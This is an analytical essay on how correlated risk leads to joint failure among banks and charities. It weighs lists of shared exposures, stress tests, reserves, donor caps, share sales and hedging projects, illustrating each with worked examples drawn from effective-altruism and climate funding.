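Spreading money over more bets is the obvious protection against joint failure, but it can have the opposite effect if everyone spreads their money the same way. Banks that do this end up with the same holdings and can all fail at once. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, argues that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but a crisis of the whole system more likely. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, add that the economic damage tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail together.

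### When everyone diversifies in the same way

Suppose there are two banks and two assets, and each asset has an independent 10% chance of collapsing.

| What the banks hold | A given bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 1% |
| Half of both, and neither bank can survive losing half | 19% | 19% |
| Half of both, and each bank can survive losing half | 1% | 1% |

In the second row, the collapse of either asset makes both banks fail, so diversifying leaves everyone worse off. In the third row, the banks fail only if both assets collapse.

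Wagner's result lies between these cases. Suppose that two assets fall independently, that each has a 7% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 3% chance of losing 60%, and that a bank fails if it loses more than a fifth of its money. If two banks hold one asset each, each bank fails 10% of the time, and both fail together 1% of the time. If they share both assets equally, a 30% fall in one asset costs each bank 15%, which it survives. Each bank then fails 6.4% of the time, but the two always fail together. On these figures, sharing is better unless two simultaneous failures do more than about 3.3 times as much harm as one.

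Wagner concludes that when a system-wide crisis has extra costs, the best amount of diversification may be very low. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify differently from one another. Both conclusions come from models, so they identify a danger but don't show how large it is in practice.

The same arithmetic applies to two charities that each get half their budget from the same two funders. If each funder has an independent 10% chance of leaving and neither charity can survive on half its income, the chance that both close is 19%, compared with 1% if each charity had its own single funder. If they can survive on half, the chance that both close stays at 1%, and each charity's own chance of closing falls from 10% to 1%. A charity with a year's spending in the bank can cover the loss of half its income for two years, so a second funder and a reserve together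 protect it better than either does alone.

### Lists and stress tests

The cheapest remedy is to list what projects share. For each project, a donor could record who ultimately supplies the money, where that fortune comes from, who advises the funder, which legal entity holds the project's assets, and which technical and political assumptions it relies on.

Shared assumptions are the hardest part of reducing joint failure. *Uncorrelated Bets* looked for a belief that all the investments seemed to share in the climate fund run by Founders Pledge, a group that advises entrepreneurs on giving. It found that they aimed to limit climate change and that none helped people adapt to it. A Founders Pledge grantmaker replied that adaptation could be a useful addition if there were promising projects, but might not be especially neglected. Finding a shared assumption doesn't settle whether a donor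 should pay to avoid it.

A list takes little staff time, but some donors want to stay anonymous. Critics could also use a public list to discredit groups with a common donor, so funders may prefer to share one privately.

A stress test estimates what would happen if several things went wrong at once. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), a speech published by InsuranceNewsNet, describes how American regulators ran their first such test after the 2008 crisis. They used economic models to estimate each bank's losses in a severe scenario, calculated how much capital each would need to keep lending, and published each bank's results.

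A charity could do a simple version on a spreadsheet. In an invented example, a research group spends $200,000 a month and has $1.2 million in savings. Funder A provides $100,000 a month, funder B $60,000 and funder C $40,000. A and B both depend on AI shares, and the group would need nine months to find new donors.

| Scenario | Monthly gap | How long savings last |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves | $100,000 | 12 months |
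| B leaves | $60,000 | 20 months |
| A and B leave | $160,000 | 7.5 months |
| A and B leave, and a clawback claim ties up $400,000 | $160,000 | 5 months |

The group could survive either loss alone but not both. It would need another $240,000 to last nine months without A and B, or $640,000 if it also had to allow for the clawback.

Someone also has to test the field as a whole, because plans that work separately can conflict. If twenty groups each count on the same donor for a $500,000 emergency grant and the donor has $3 million to spare, only six of them can get the full amount.

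### How capital rules and stress tests have worked for banks

There is good evidence that capital helps banks survive crises. *Back to the basics in banking* (2010) found that better-capitalised banks better withstood extreme conditions, and that the relationship was stronger in turbulent times. Regulators raised capital requirements after 2008, and the largest American banks got through the pandemic shock of 2020 without failing. But governments and central banks supported the economy so heavily that nobody can tell how the banks would have fared without that support.

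Stress tests have missed some serious weaknesses. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test in July 2010, and by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve did not yet require the bank to take its stress test, and the test might not have helped, because the severe scenarios of that period assumed falling interest rates.

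Banks also have a reason to want easier tests, since the results affect how much capital they must hold. Banks and business groups challenged the Federal Reserve's tests in court in December 2024, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. In a proposal the following year, the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on its models to make the tests more transparent and accountable. Michael Barr, one of its governors, opposed the change. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that banks would game the published models and that the test would give "illusory comfort". His warning was a prediction, made after he had lost the argument, and is not evidence that banks had already gamed the models.

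In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) left banks' existing stress-test capital requirements in place until 2027 so it could consider comments before calculating new requirements. Barr (2026) objected that this froze the requirements at outdated levels. The 2026 test also assumed that banks could sell some securitised products within three months instead of twelve. Someone interviewed by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, called this "a bit aggressive". Many such securities became very hard to sell in 2008.

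Grantmakers could run into the same problem if they made a stress test a condition of funding. Charities would prepare for the scenario in the test, and might hide weaknesses they would have admitted in private. Changing the scenario every year and using the results to offer help would reduce this, but would make charities harder to compare.

### Reserves

A reserve protects against many shocks, including ones nobody has thought of. Some organisations linked to effective altruism have formal rules on how much to keep. GiveWell tries to hold enough to operate for two years, after counting a cautious estimate of its expected income, and grants out the rest. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, has an *Excess funding* policy under which it passes on anything above two years of runway.

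The upper limits exist because money held in reserve is not funding charitable work. CharityWatch, which rates American charities, lowers a charity's grade if its available assets would cover three years or more of its budget. Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs later* reports a similar complaint from GiveDirectly, which feared that the delay would hinder efforts to end extreme poverty. GiveDirectly had not received money from GiveWell since 2015 and did not expect any that year, so it had little direct stake in the decision.

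The faster work loses value when delayed, the harder it is to justify holding a reserve. Suppose that $1 million does 10% less good if a group spends it a year later, and that the group has a 10% chance each year of a funding shock it could survive only with this reserve. Holding the reserve loses the equivalent of $100,000 a year, so it is worthwhile if closing the group would destroy more than $1 million of value. A loss that large is plausible for a team that took years to build. If a year's delay instead halved the value of the work, closure would have to destroy more than $5 million of value to justify the reserve.

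Groups can hold much less in reserve if they pool their money. Suppose each of ten groups has a 10% chance of needing $1 million in a given year. If these needs are independent, a joint fund of $3 million will be enough about 99% of the time, whereas separate reserves would total $10 million. But if all ten depend on one funder and lose it, the joint fund can rescue only three of them. A pool therefore works well for accidents that happen to one group at a time. Groups need their own savings or a much larger pool to survive the loss of a major funder, and the pool's money should not come from that funder.

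### Separate donors, advisers and legal entities

A new donor adds most protection if their wealth comes from a different source than existing donors' wealth and they have different advisers. A commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets* suggested raising more money from industries such as energy, healthcare and transport, partly by encouraging people who want to earn money for charity to work in them. This could take decades. Approaching people who are already rich would be quicker, but they may have other priorities.

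Independent advice is not enough to prevent joint failure. According to the Founders Pledge grantmaker, Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund, rather than adding to Open Philanthropy's budget, partly to avoid making the same bets. But his fortune still paid for all of the Future Fund's grants.

Charities can also limit their dependence on any one donor. GiveWell's *Unrestricted Fund* page caps each donor's contribution at 20% of the operating budget. With a year's spending in reserve, an organisation could cover the loss of a donor that size for five years. But charities can relax such rules. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* raised the limit for the foundation Good Ventures to 50% of the Open Philanthropy Project's costs, which had grown to about half of GiveWell's operating expenses. Under a strict cap, GiveWell would have had to find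 other donors for the project or keep it smaller.

More donors also mean more paperwork. If each one requires three weeks of applications and reports a year, five donors take up 15 weeks of staff time. That is about 4% of the working year for a team of eight and 16% for a team of two. Donors could reduce this work by accepting the same application form while still deciding separately, but the higher risk of funding a harmful project would remain.

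Legal separation, which Effective Ventures chose after FTX failed, adds running costs because each new charity needs its own board, accounts and insurance. It makes the most sense for projects with large savings or a high risk of lawsuits, and the least sense for a two-person project that owns almost nothing.

### Selling concentrated shares

Donors whose wealth is mostly in one company can reduce their shared exposure by selling shares. Dickens (2022), in *The Risk of Concentrating Wealth in a Single Asset*, found that from 1960 to 2015 the average large American company's shares had an annual standard deviation of 40%, and those of the very largest companies 27%, compared with about 16% for the whole market. On average, a single company's shares offer no extra return for this risk.

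The main cost of selling is tax. In the worst case Dickens considers, a Californian in the top bracket would pay 33.3% of the gain. A donor who sold $100 million of shares that originally cost almost nothing would keep about $67 million, and would come out ahead only if the share price later fell by more than a third.

Dickens estimates that moving to a global mix of shares and bonds, with some borrowing, was historically worth 3.7% a year. At that rate, the move takes about 4 years to make up for a 15% tax and 11 years for a 33.3% tax. However, part of the 3.7% is the value of lower risk to a cautious investor, not extra money, and Dickens doubts that altruists should be that cautious. His data also come from 1973 to 2013, when bonds did unusually well. Donors can diversify without borrowing, and LTCM's collapse is a good reason not to borrow much.

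Donors can largely avoid the tax on money that will go to charity anyway. American donors can give the shares directly, or put them in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later gifts. The fund can then sell without paying capital gains tax. Dickens puts typical fees at 0.6% a year and notes that these funds usually offer only a few investments. Owners of a large stake also need to sell slowly, because a rushed sale would push the price down.

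Dickens makes an exception for shares that few other altruists can own, such as those of a small private company. Keeping them can diversify the movement's wealth as a whole even though it concentrates the owner's. Anthropic's shares may once have partly qualified because outsiders could not easily buy them, but many AI safety supporters already owned them. Now that anyone can buy the shares, the exception is harder to justify. Mission-correlated investing is a reason to keep some AI shares, but not to keep most of one's wealth in a single company.

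### Projects that do well when others fail

Some projects are valuable because they would do the most good if other projects failed. Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (2021) includes such projects in a strategy it calls "robust diversification". For example, new clean technology helps least where countries have already committed to coal plants and other long-lived infrastructure, and preventing those commitments matters most there. Founders Pledge's fund therefore supports both kinds of work.

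The strategy gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Founders Pledge thought the mildest climate scenario it compared was about three times as likely as the most severe one, but that additional emissions would do 28 times as much damage in the severe one. The severe scenario therefore contributed almost nine times as much expected damage as the mildest one.

Founders Pledge illustrates the reasoning with made-up probabilities:

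| | 3 degrees of warming | 6 degrees of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream clean technologies succeed | 40% | 10% |
| Mainstream clean technologies fail | 10% | 40% |

To extend the example, suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions does 1 unit of good at 3 degrees and 5 units at 6 degrees. A grant that avoids a tonne only if mainstream technologies succeed has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.9 units. One that avoids a tonne only if they fail has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.1 units. Each has a 50% chance of working, but the second does more than twice as much expected good because it is more likely to work at 6 degrees. In this case, the donor gives up no expected value by hedging.

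American climate politics later provided a partial test. In *Robust to Risk*, a Founders Pledge report, Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that climate donors had given left-leaning groups at least ten times as much as right-of-centre ones. In 2025 a Republican government repealed about half of the country's climate policy and funding. It cut most tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars, but kept those for sources that can run at any time, such as nuclear power. Founders Pledge had long supported the Clean Air Task Force, which works on such technologies. The survival of these credits fits the theory that the portfolio would hold up under a hostile government, but Republicans already liked those technologies and might have kept the credits without any grants.

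The strategy was also hard to follow. Founders Pledge warned in 2021 that political support could reverse, but Ackva and colleagues admit that the organization didn't invest heavily in work that addressed this risk until 2023. They also point out that splitting money between the United States and the European Union protects less than it seems to, because climate policy faces similar opposition in both. In 2026 the energy crisis that followed the Iran war changed climate politics in Asia, Europe and the United States at the same time, although the effects differed.

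The climate fund's donors are much less diverse than its projects. Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026) reports a single gift of $60 million from an anonymous donor, a third of everything the fund had received. It was the third straight year of large anonymous support. The fund also aims to spend all donations within a year because it believes climate grants quickly become less cost-effective. This policy left it free to respond when the climate funder Breakthrough Energy unexpectedly collapsed in 2025, but the fund would have little to fall back on if its largest donor stopped giving.

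By analogy, an AI safety donor could pay for emergency plans that would matter most if prevention failed, or support advocates whom the next government would trust if the current one lost power. Choosing safety techniques with different weaknesses follows the same principle.

### When the price is too high

Diversification can mean funding a project that is less likely to succeed. Suppose two research groups rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is wrong, both fail. If it is right, each has an independent 80% chance of success, so each group's overall chance is 40%. A donor who already funds one of them can add either the other or a third group that doesn't need the assumption but has only a 20% chance of success.

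| Second group funded | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Same assumption | 0.8 | 48% |
| Different assumption | 0.6 | 52% |

If every success adds the same amount of good, the safer-looking choice reduces the total good by a quarter. If one success is enough, the safer-looking choice is slightly better, and it would stay better as long as the third group's chance of success was above about 13%.

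Separation can also weaken coordination. When a policy campaign needs every stage to succeed, a single funder can keep all the teams on the same timetable, but any one of several independent funders could stop the whole effort by leaving.

The table gives conditions for each remedy, based on analysis instead of measured results.

| Remedy | Worth its price when | Poor value when |
|---|---|---|
| List of shared exposures | Donors would change some grants because of it | Every project already has the same unavoidable exposure |
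| Stress test | There is still time to save or find new donors | Charities can pass by preparing for one known scenario |
| Reserve | A closed team would be hard to rebuild | The work will soon be too late to matter |
| New donors and advisers | Their wealth and judgement are really separate | They give small grants with heavy paperwork |
| Legal separation | One project could face a large claim | The projects own little and face few legal risks |
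| Selling shares | Other donors own the same company | Tax is high and few other donors can own it |
| Offsetting projects | One success is enough, or failure elsewhere makes the work more valuable | Results add up and the backup is much weaker |

Some remedies also make others harder. Ten projects in one charity can share a reserve, but if they become legally separate, each needs its own. A charity with two years of savings may find it harder to attract a second donor, because donors can reasonably decide that other groups need the money more.
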